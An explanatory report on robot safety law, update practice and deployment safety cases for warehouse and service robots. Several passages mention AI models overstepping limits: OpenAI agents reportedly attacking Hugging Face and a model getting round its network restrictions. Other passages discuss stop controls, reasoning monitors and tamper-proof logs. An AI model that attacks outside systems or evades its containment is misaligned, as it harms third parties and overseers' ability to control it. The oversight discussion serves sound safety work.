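The last requirement is difficult for a two-legged robot to satisfy. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. An assessor could still reasonably ask why the robot needs legs to work in a flat corridor.

The regulation refers to machines with "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't define any levels. For machines whose behaviour evolves, it requires control systems that keep them within a defined task and movement space, so the manufacturer has to define that space no matter how autonomous the robot is.

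The regulation doesn't cover household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. The maker of a home robot therefore has to determine which law applies before reusing a safety case written for a hospital.

Manufacturers can simplify the assessment by following harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) shows a project to adopt the balancing-robot standard in Europe, but the Commission hasn't listed the standard yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science as well to limit their liability.

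### Safety components that learn

The rules are stricter for a safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it, whether the manufacturer sells it separately or builds it into the robot. The European Union's reasons are that such systems depend on data, are opaque and may increase the probability and severity of harm. A robot doesn't need another outside assessment just because it contains a safety function that a notified body has already assessed.

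This rule concerns safety functions, so the policy that chooses how the linen robot picks up a bag doesn't trigger it merely by learning. The manufacturer may be able to assess the robot without a notified body if a conventional scanner and brakes protect people, but may need one if a learned detector determines when the robot can move closer to a patient.

The rules are less clear for a neural network that learned during development but can no longer change. The European Union excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network doesn't learn on the ward, but nobody programmed its responses individually. Manufacturers should settle this with a notified body early, because the answer determines who has to assess the robot.

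The law also limits what may change after sale. Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. If a robot's behaviour evolves, someone must be able to correct it at any time. The robot must be able to record safety-related decisions made by its software, with each record kept for a year. It must also be able to log versions of its safety software for five years after installation.

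### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. At first, high-risk AI in a machine came under both that law and the Machinery Regulation, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues called "confusing and tangled".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved most of the rules for such machines into the Machinery Regulation. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to these machines. The Commission must add the missing AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text that sets the deadline. The requirements will cover subjects such as training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

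| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its existing rules on machines that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for high-risk systems in machinery, added to the Machinery Regulation |

A robot could still come under the AI Act's December 2027 rules if it is used for one of the purposes the Act lists, such as certain kinds of facial recognition.

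The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for more than a year and a half without the new AI requirements. Its other safety requirements still apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. During this period, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act once they are available.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that AI that only automates a job or makes it more convenient doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could cover a robot's grasping policy, which automates work but could hurt someone if nothing else limits the arm. The manufacturer has a better argument that the policy is not a safety component if a separate safety function covers the hazards the policy could cause, including dropped objects.

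### The United States

OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots. It applies general rules, including those for guarding machines and locking off their energy supply before servicing. The lock-off rule covers repairs and cleaning, when many robot-related deaths occur. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

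Industry groups write more detailed consensus standards. ANSI/A3 R15.06 is the US version of ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Following them is usually voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it. But after an accident, OSHA can use a consensus standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it.

OSHA's duties fall mainly on employers, so a US hospital can't assume that a regulator approved the robot before it arrived. OSHA also protects workers rather than patients. A patient injured by the robot would have to rely on other law, such as product liability and the hospital's duty of care.

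### When a change is a "substantial modification"

In the EU, a person who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part and has to carry out a new conformity assessment. The European Union defines a substantial modification by several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
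2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk.
4. The change calls either for a new guard or protective device that requires altering the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Ordinary repairs don't reopen approval if the machine still meets the requirements. A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use doesn't become a manufacturer.

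The fourth condition makes the definition narrow. Suppose a new grasping policy lowers the linen robot's success rate from 97% to 80%. The old trials no longer reflect the robot's performance, but if the change needs no new guard or stabilising measure, it isn't a substantial modification. A hospital that waited for the law to require a new assessment would keep relying on the 97% figure.

The following table applies the definition to invented changes.

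| Change | Evidence it weakens | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned update to the grasping policy | Success, recovery and intervention rates | No |
| Gripper from another supplier | Grip, contact pressure and behaviour when power fails | Only if unplanned and in need of the listed protection |
| Load beyond the planned limit | Braking distance and stability | Probably, if the robot needs a counterweight |
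| Newly polished floor | Braking distance and wheel slip | No, because the machine is the same |
| Move to a children's ward | Success rate and people's behaviour near the robot | No, because the machine is the same |

The load shows how far one change can spread. Suppose the empty robot weighs 80 kilograms and brakes from 1 metre per second at 2 metres per second squared. With 40 kilograms of linen on board, the same braking force slows it at only 1.33 metres per second squared. Braking takes 0.75 seconds instead of 0.5, during which a person walking towards the robot also gets closer. Under the earlier assumptions, the separation distance becomes

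$$1.6(0.1 + 0.75) + 0.1 + 0.375 + 0.85 + 0.1 \approx 2.8 \text{ metres}$$

instead of 2.26. The robot can no longer keep its distance from someone passing in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Its scanner may be as reliable as before, so that evidence survives, but its distance setting is wrong.

Moving a robot to another ward may take it outside its operating domain, although the move doesn't modify the machine. The hospital then has to repeat the parts of its assessment that depended on the old ward, even if the manufacturer's declaration remains valid. US employers, too, must continue to control recognised hazards after every change, whether or not the change is classed as substantial.

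### Self-revision and approval

Systems score higher on the AAI scale for making changes that an approval process has to control. Self-revision has the largest weight, and a robot must add new equipment and benefit from it to pass the AAI-3 gate.

To measure a revision, Chojecki compares the revised system with a frozen copy:

$$\Delta C = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{revised}} - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{frozen}}$$

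Suppose the robot's success rate rises from 80% to 90% after it revises its policy, while the frozen copy's success rate rises from 80% to 84% because the ward is quieter. The revision then accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points. The comparison is sound, and an approver could use it too.

A second factor records how much of the change the system proposed, implemented and validated by itself:

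$$\rho = \alpha_P a_P + \alpha_I a_I + \alpha_V a_V$$

Each $a$ is the share of a stage done without people, and the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. If the stages have equal weights, $\rho$ is 1 when the system does everything and 0.67 when an engineer does all the acceptance checks. So the independent check that a hospital would want lowers $\rho$.

The score for using tools also includes a term that grows with the number of tool categories, $|\mathcal{T}|$:

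$$\frac{\log(1 + |\mathcal{T}|)}{\log(1 + S_{\max})}$$

With $S_{\max}$ at 15, going from three categories to seven raises this term from 0.50 to 0.75. A new tool in software may be a database connection, but on a robot it may be a gripper that has different edges and weight and fails differently when the power goes off. The term doesn't subtract anything for the extra hazards.

Adaptation has benefits. Suppose the linen robot squeezes a 2-kilogram bag with 22 newtons per finger. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, it needs about 20, so the grip holds. After months of wear lower the coefficient to 0.4, it needs about 25, and a robot that can't adapt starts dropping bags. Gripper pads, floors and lighting can change even when the software doesn't, so evidence can still go out of date. A ban on all adaptation could also leave a known fault in place while paperwork delays an approved fix.

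The opposing argument is that test results apply only to the version tested. If the robot rewrites its policy every night, a 200-run trial in March may have tested a policy that the robot no longer uses in April. Average performance can also improve while a new danger goes unnoticed. Perlo and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing regulation, that continuous learning challenges the usual methods of safety testing.

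Designers can avoid much of the conflict by separating adaptation within tested limits from changes to those limits. For example, a controller could tighten the grip whenever it detects slipping, up to 30 newtons, and engineers could test it across that whole range. The approved version would then include the rule for adapting. If the robot raised the limit to 60 newtons on its own, it would need a new assessment.

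EU law is compatible with this approach. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover "future updates or developments" of the software that are foreseeable when the robot goes on sale. A manufacturer can't test a policy that doesn't exist yet, but it can set limits on speed, force and operating area for every future policy, and test the safety functions that enforce those limits. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device makers get certain planned changes authorised in advance, together with the method for testing them.

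### Releasing an update

For a frozen release, the developer stops changing the software, gives it a version number and tests that exact version. The hospital then installs the same files. The release has to include everything that affects behaviour: the learned policy, controller settings, firmware and safety configuration. If the robot calls a language model over the internet, the contract should fix that model's version too, or its provider could change the robot's planning remotely. The robots can still collect examples of their failures for the developer to use in training the next release elsewhere.

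Next come regression tests, which repeat old tests to find out whether an update has broken something that used to work. The tester needs to look at each task separately. Suppose the results from 1,000 trials of each task are:

| Task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bag | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| Open a door | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Both together | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The update raises the overall success rate but nearly doubles failures at doors. If a robot that fails at a door blocks a fire exit, the hospital should reject the update or keep the old door policy.

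A tester needs about 2,300 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 99% to 98%. At 40 trips a night, one robot would need nearly two months to test one version. Developers can save time by using simulation to look for new faults, then repeating the physical tests most relevant to the change. They should repeat the staged encounters with a dummy whenever an update affects speed, braking or the detection of people.

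Staged rollout limits the damage from whatever those tests miss. Suppose a hospital chain has 100 robots, each working eight hours a night, and the new version bumps into someone once every 200 hours on average. If the chain updates five robots for two weeks, they work 560 hours and have a 94% chance of at least one collision. They would average about three collisions, compared with 56 if the chain had updated every robot at once.

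Two weeks is still too short to reveal a fault that rarely causes a serious injury, so the chain needs to check the safety functions first and, if no problems appear in those two weeks, extend the rollout gradually. It also needs to keep the old version ready to reinstall and decide before the rollout which events would require reinstalling it.

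## What a deployment case would need to show

A deployment case explains why the evidence collected about a robot, taken together, justifies putting it to work. For a warehouse that wants to run robots around its staff, that evidence can include trial results, intervention logs, a failure rate for the scanner and the maker's declaration of conformity. The part of the case about safety follows a format called a safety case, which Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965. The rest covers whether the robots are worth having.

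### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone". Evidence is data, such as the record of 3,000 staged encounters with a dummy. The argument is the set of reasons the data support the claim. Here, the reasons are that the dummy moved as people do, the floor was as slippery as the warehouse's, and the robot ran the same software it will run in use.

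Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a software model's published case for going straight from evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reviewer of such a case can check that the tests took place, but not whether they were the right tests.

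UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, helped to spread the use of safety cases. Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that safety cases have become best practice for these vehicles since the standard came out in 2020. UL requires the case to cover the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. For a robot, that would include the charger, the network and the remote operators. The developer must also keep a hazard log, a running list of what could cause harm and what anyone has done about it. The standard contains long lists of prompts, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary and "possibly not sufficient", so a team that answers every prompt can still miss a hazard.

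The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies to autonomous systems of all kinds. It starts from the claim that a system is safe enough throughout its working life, and divides this into one claim about operation inside the approved domain and another about operation outside it. Inside the domain, developers have to show that they found the hazardous scenarios, wrote rules of behaviour that deal with each one, and turned those rules into requirements for individual parts. For example, a rule about keeping a distance from people leads to requirements for the scanner's range and the strength of the brakes.

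At important points, the York guide also calls for a second argument about confidence, such as reasons to believe that the list of scenarios is complete. For machine-learning components, it refers developers to a companion guide, AMLAS, which covers topics such as training data and testing the trained model.

Hawkins and colleagues leave open what "sufficiently safe" means. They report that the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

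Someone at the warehouse, whom Feakins and colleagues call the risk owner, must therefore either accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may refuse a further safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a warehouse director could hardly refuse a $500 rim that stops containers from sliding off a tray.

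### Safety cases for software models

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have been interested in safety cases since 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release.

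Some claims in these cases have close equivalents for robots, such as the claim that the system can't do the dangerous thing at all. A robot maker can support this claim by fitting motors too weak to press harder than 140 newtons, and anyone with a force gauge can check the limit. The claim is harder to establish for software, because a model that fails a hacking test may succeed with a better prompt or tools.

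Another shared claim is that barriers will contain the system even if it misbehaves. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, much as a factory puts a robot arm behind a fence. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

Both kinds of case also rely on monitoring, but people have less time to respond when the system is a robot. OpenAI can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 35 metres in that time. OpenAI's monitors can also look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, but a robot policy that outputs only motor commands produces no written reasoning to check.

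Because a robot has a body, its deployment case must cover braking, balance and what happens to a held object when the power fails. It must also cover the floors, doors and slopes at the site, so the same robot needs a partly new case for every building. The case must also cover bystanders, who never chose to use the robot and may not know how it behaves.

The size of the harm differs too. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential framework for software cases that defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A single warehouse robot is very unlikely to cause either, so a case confined to catastrophes would omit injuries such as crushed feet.

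The deployment case for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also needs to show that the robot accepts adequate instructions and rejects others. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes both claims in its partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a car. A warehouse robot would likewise need to refuse an instruction to leave a container on the stairs.

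Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for software concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe. Aircraft engineers argue mainly from their design decisions, and tests such as hitting a propeller with a bird are only one step. For robots too, a month without collisions is much better evidence if the designers can also explain why a collision was unlikely.

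### One case in full

The table sets out an invented case for a warehouse that wants six mobile manipulators to carry plastic containers weighing up to 15 kilograms from shelves to a conveyor 40 metres away. Each robot uses a learned policy to pick up the containers and shares the aisle with staff on foot.

| Claim | Main evidence | A result that would defeat it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stated operating domain matches the site | Survey of every shift | Forklifts use the aisle at night, and the domain omits them | Warehouse safety manager |
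| 2. The hazard log covers the foreseeable hazards | Analysis of each decision the robot makes | A reviewer or a trial finds a serious hazard that isn't in the log | Independent safety engineer |
| 3. Safety functions protect people when the policy errs | Component failure rates and tests with deliberately bad commands | The robot breaches its minimum distance in one valid test | Outside test laboratory |
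| 4. At least 99% of containers arrive without help | 1,000 trips on site, confirmed by barcode scans | A fifth failure | Warehouse staff, using their own scans |
| 5. Operators can handle the expected faults | Staged faults during ordinary shifts | An operator approves an unsafe plan | Human-factors specialist |
| 6. Each robot delivers 24 containers an hour with safeguards on | Two weeks of normal work with the safety settings locked | A lower average, or a changed setting | Operations and safety managers together |
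| 7. Staff monitor changes and incidents and can withdraw the robots | Version records, incident log and a withdrawal drill | An auditor finds an unrecorded update or incident | Outside auditor and staff representatives |

The robot's maker supplies much of the evidence but doesn't make the final check on any claim. Before the trials begin, the warehouse writes down which results would be enough to reject a claim, because it will be tempted to explain them away afterwards.

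### The domain and its hazards

The description of the domain must include whatever could change how safely the robot works. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "doors" isn't enough if some are translucent, because a laser scanner may not detect them. "People" may likewise need to be split into adults and children. But the description can't include everything. Ten features with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, so somebody has to judge which details matter.

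The work can also differ from its description. ZDNet Korea reports that Agility found the work at a customer's site less structured than it had expected, and that its humanoid Digit had to learn to stack surplus containers to one side. A deployment case that covered only carrying would have left out the risk of a stack toppling.

The robot then has to recognise when it is leaving its domain, often from indirect signs. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car can't directly measure whether the rain is too heavy, so it uses its automatic wipers' switch to the fast setting as the limit. The warehouse robot could use wheel slip to detect a wet floor. The threshold needs a margin because sensors respond late, and the robot shouldn't switch back and forth when a reading hovers around the limit. Once outside its domain, the robot could set the container down at the side of the aisle and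 call an operator.

For each action a system could take, Hawkins and colleagues look for hazards by comparing what is really there with what the system has detected. If the container robot has detected someone in its path, it can carry on and hit them, slow down and hit them less hard, go round them, or stop. Stopping may also be hazardous if the robot blocks an exit. If the robot hasn't detected the person, it will probably carry on at full speed. It may also mistake a shadow for an obstacle and stop, and a worker pushing a trolley behind it could then run into it.

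The same error can have very different consequences. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor can make the impact worse by lengthening the braking distance. The hazard log should therefore record who might be near the robot and in what conditions, as well as what the robot might do wrong.

### Safeguards, tasks and operators

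To test the third claim, engineers can disconnect the learned policy and send the worst commands they can think of, such as driving at full speed towards a dummy. If the scanner and brakes work, the robot should still stop. But the scanner can't prevent a drop if the command is to open the gripper during a lift. A 15-kilogram container lands with about 147 joules when it falls from 1 metre, compared with 29 joules from 20 centimetres. The designers could keep containers low near people and use a separate controller to keep the gripper closed above a set height.

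Much of the safety argument depends on the claim that the safety functions hold. Six robots that each deliver 24 containers an hour make 1,152 deliveries in an eight-hour shift, so a 1% failure rate means about 12 failures. Most of those failures would cause delays or damage goods as long as the safety functions hold. A 99% success rate would be far too low if they didn't, because any failure could then injure someone.

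To test the success rate, the warehouse plans 1,000 trips and allows four failures. If the trips are independent, this result would support a true rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. With a fifth failure, the measured rate would still be 99.5% and the robot may well be good enough, but the trial would not have shown it at that confidence level. The warehouse should record protective stops separately.

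The fifth claim depends on how often the robots call for help and whether the operator can see what is wrong. If 1% of trips need help, six robots call about three times every two hours, which one operator can easily manage. Seeing what is wrong can be harder. In *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (2020), remote operators used a mobile manipulator to load and unload machines. A camera fixed to the base made it hard for them to understand the scene quickly. They felt that the automatically planned routes ran too close to obstacles, and they found it difficult to verify that a plan was safe.

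A warehouse that treats the operator's approval as a safeguard should test whether the operator catches unsafe plans. It could mix a few unsafe plans into the ordinary ones during a simulated session and record how many the operator approves. If operators approve any of the unsafe plans, the warehouse needs better cameras or a deployment case that doesn't depend on their approval.

### Working rate and withdrawal

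*A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a warehouse where workers cross robots' paths. Each robot has to avoid collisions and also slow down, which adds protection without halting the delivery.

In the invented warehouse, a robot drives 80 metres per round trip and spends 40 seconds picking up and setting down the container. At 1 metre per second, the trip takes 120 seconds, or 30 trips an hour. If the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second for a quarter of the distance because people are near, the trip takes 140 seconds. If 1% of these trips also fail and each failure adds three minutes, the robot delivers about 25 containers an hour. It can then make one 20-second protective stop every three trips and still meet the target of 24.

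If people are near for half the distance, the rate falls to about 22 and the claim fails, even though the robot hasn't changed. The maker's figure from a quieter aisle therefore doesn't show that the claim holds in a busier one.

Hawkins and colleagues limit their guide to work done before deployment, but their top claim covers the system's whole life. The warehouse therefore needs conditions for withdrawing the robots, such as an injury that needs treatment, a person whom the scanner failed to detect, or two containers dropped in a walkway within a week. The control that stops the fleet shouldn't depend on the learned policy. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built its stop control into the systems that run its models, so that OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each research project to shut itself down.

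The operator also has to be able to manage without the robots if they are withdrawn. After one of its models got round its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Managers of a warehouse that no longer has enough staff to carry containers by hand would find an 11-day halt very hard to accept, and might play down an incident to avoid one. The drill should therefore include running the warehouse without robots for a shift.

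The finished case depends on all seven claims. If a reader is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 70% sure ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$) that all seven are true.

### A fenced arm and a service robot

The seven claims also apply to other robots, but the difficult ones change.

| Claim | Warehouse mobile manipulator | Fenced industrial arm | Service robot in a home or hospital |
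|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Aisles, containers, trained staff and occasional visitors | One cell and a list of parts | Rooms that change daily, with patients, children or pets |
| Hazards | Collisions, dropped containers, blocked exits | Crushing during repairs and after a restart | Falls, spills and pressure on frail skin |
| Safety functions | Scanner, brakes and a gripper that holds without power | Gate interlock, power lock-off and a restart button outside the cell | Low force and speed at all times, with special limits where the robot must touch people |
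| Task success | 1,000 trips in the aisle | Long production runs with the real parts | Separate trials of each task across many rooms or homes |
| Operators | Remote staff who can't easily see the scene | Technicians who enter the cell | Nurses with other duties, or untrained residents |
| Working rate | Containers an hour with people present | Parts an hour, including time for repairs | Staff or household time saved, minus time spent helping |
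| Monitoring | Site incident log and fleet stop | Records of changes to the program, tools and fence | Hospital incident reports; in homes, mostly the maker's remote data |

The fence shortens much of the arm's case. Even if a learned policy chose every movement, people outside would be just as safe, as long as the fence could withstand the arm and anything it threw. The detailed evidence has to cover gates, restarts and repairs, because those involve people entering the fenced area. If the factory later removes the fence, the third claim no longer holds, even if the arm has a long record of good production.

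Homes lack most of those who check the robot's safety in the warehouse case. Agility's safety engineer told the Seoul conference that a robot may fold towels well on video, but a real home may contain a baby or a pet. A family can't survey its own floor plan for hazards or run a thousand trials. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, and the case for an outside assessor is strongest in homes. Monitoring is also more intrusive there, because a robot that records its near misses may also record family life and, unlike a fixed camera, can follow people from room to room.

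A deployment case would also need to show how people react to the robot. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, argued that a robotic co-worker must meet people's innate expectations if they are to be safe around it and trust it. On a ward, a robot that stops at the right distance would pass a test with a dummy, but a patient who didn't expect it to stop could step back and fall.

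### From the cage to shared space

Agility's engineer proposes starting robots in a closed-off work cell, then having them work alongside people, and only then allowing close interaction. He puts homes last because operators of industrial sites can control who enters and train them. This order suits Agility's business, since it sells robots to industry, but his reason is sound.

The argument for staging is that safe operation at one stage is evidence that the next will be safe. This is true for some of the claims. A thousand hours in a cage can show how often the gripper slips, how the brakes wear and how often the software crashes. These results should mostly carry over to a shared aisle if the containers, floor and software stay the same.

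Hours of testing in an empty cage provide little evidence of how well a robot detects people. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a detector has a flaw that makes it miss one person in 500. After 5,000 hours in an empty cage without a collision, the chance is still even, because the detector would have produced the same record with or without the flaw.

Now suppose the robot works among people for 100 hours and meets ten an hour, while independent cameras record whether it detects them. A flawed detector would get through 1,000 encounters without a miss only 13.5% of the time. If a sound one never misses, a clean record lowers the probability of the flaw to

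$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.998^{1000}}{0.5 \times 0.998^{1000} + 0.5} \approx 12\%$$

So 100 hours among people can provide far more evidence about this hazard than 5,000 hours without them. But a flawed detector would miss two people on average during the test. The warehouse can reduce the danger by first recording whether the detector detects people walking past outside the fence. It can then open the aisle on a quiet shift, with the robot unloaded and moving slowly enough that it would only lightly bump anyone it missed.

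Removing the fence also means that people depend on the scanner for protection, perhaps for the first time. While the fence was up, it protected them even if the scanner didn't work. OpenAI describes a similar shift in software. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access.

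Each stage should therefore test the safeguard that the next stage will depend on. The warehouse should change one condition at a time, for example adding people before it adds heavier containers. If it changed both at once and near misses doubled, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. The requirement for moving to the next stage should be a number of encounters with people rather than hours of operation, since a robot can accumulate hours in an empty aisle.

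### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report a similar criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases for software harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

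Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They say the problem comes from writing the case at the end, when the design is fixed and the only remaining question is whether to release it. An engineer who starts early may find that a claim has no support while there is still time to change the design, for example by replacing the gripper.

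The reply is only partly convincing, because starting early doesn't make the writers impartial. A team can gather favourable evidence for three years as easily as for three weeks. The warehouse arrangements address this bias more directly, because the warehouse decides in advance which results would defeat the case, and people other than the maker look for them.

Some proposals for software go further and add a "risk case", a separate argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history doesn't show that the method would fail for robots, but a second full document may not be worth the effort. It would take less work to give a reviewer a week on site and permission to look for flaws in the safety case.

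### Access to the data

The maker knows how the policy was trained, which earlier versions failed and what happened at other sites, while a buyer may see only selected parts of this information. Agility's engineer said that robots earn trust through their operating record rather than through belief. If only the maker can read that record, customers still have to rely on the maker's account of it.

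The warehouse can produce much of the evidence itself. It can survey its aisles, scan the containers, test its operators and count deliveries without seeing how the policy works internally. Claims about hazards, safety functions and software changes are harder to check. A maker with trade secrets to protect could show the details to an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement, who would report the findings to the warehouse. Feng and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for software agents, in which a third party issues certificates that describe how an agent behaves.

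Logs also need protection, since a maker that can edit them could remove unfavorable entries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping its agents' records in storage where data can't be altered once written. A robot buyer could require the same in its contract, along with a copy of the logs that the warehouse controls.

None of this gives a small buyer much bargaining power, and an assessor paid by the maker may hesitate to fail its robot. But the buyer can still treat missing data as a gap in the evidence. If the maker won't say how often its scanner has failed to detect people at other sites, the third claim lacks that support, and the warehouse can keep the fence up until it has evidence of its own.
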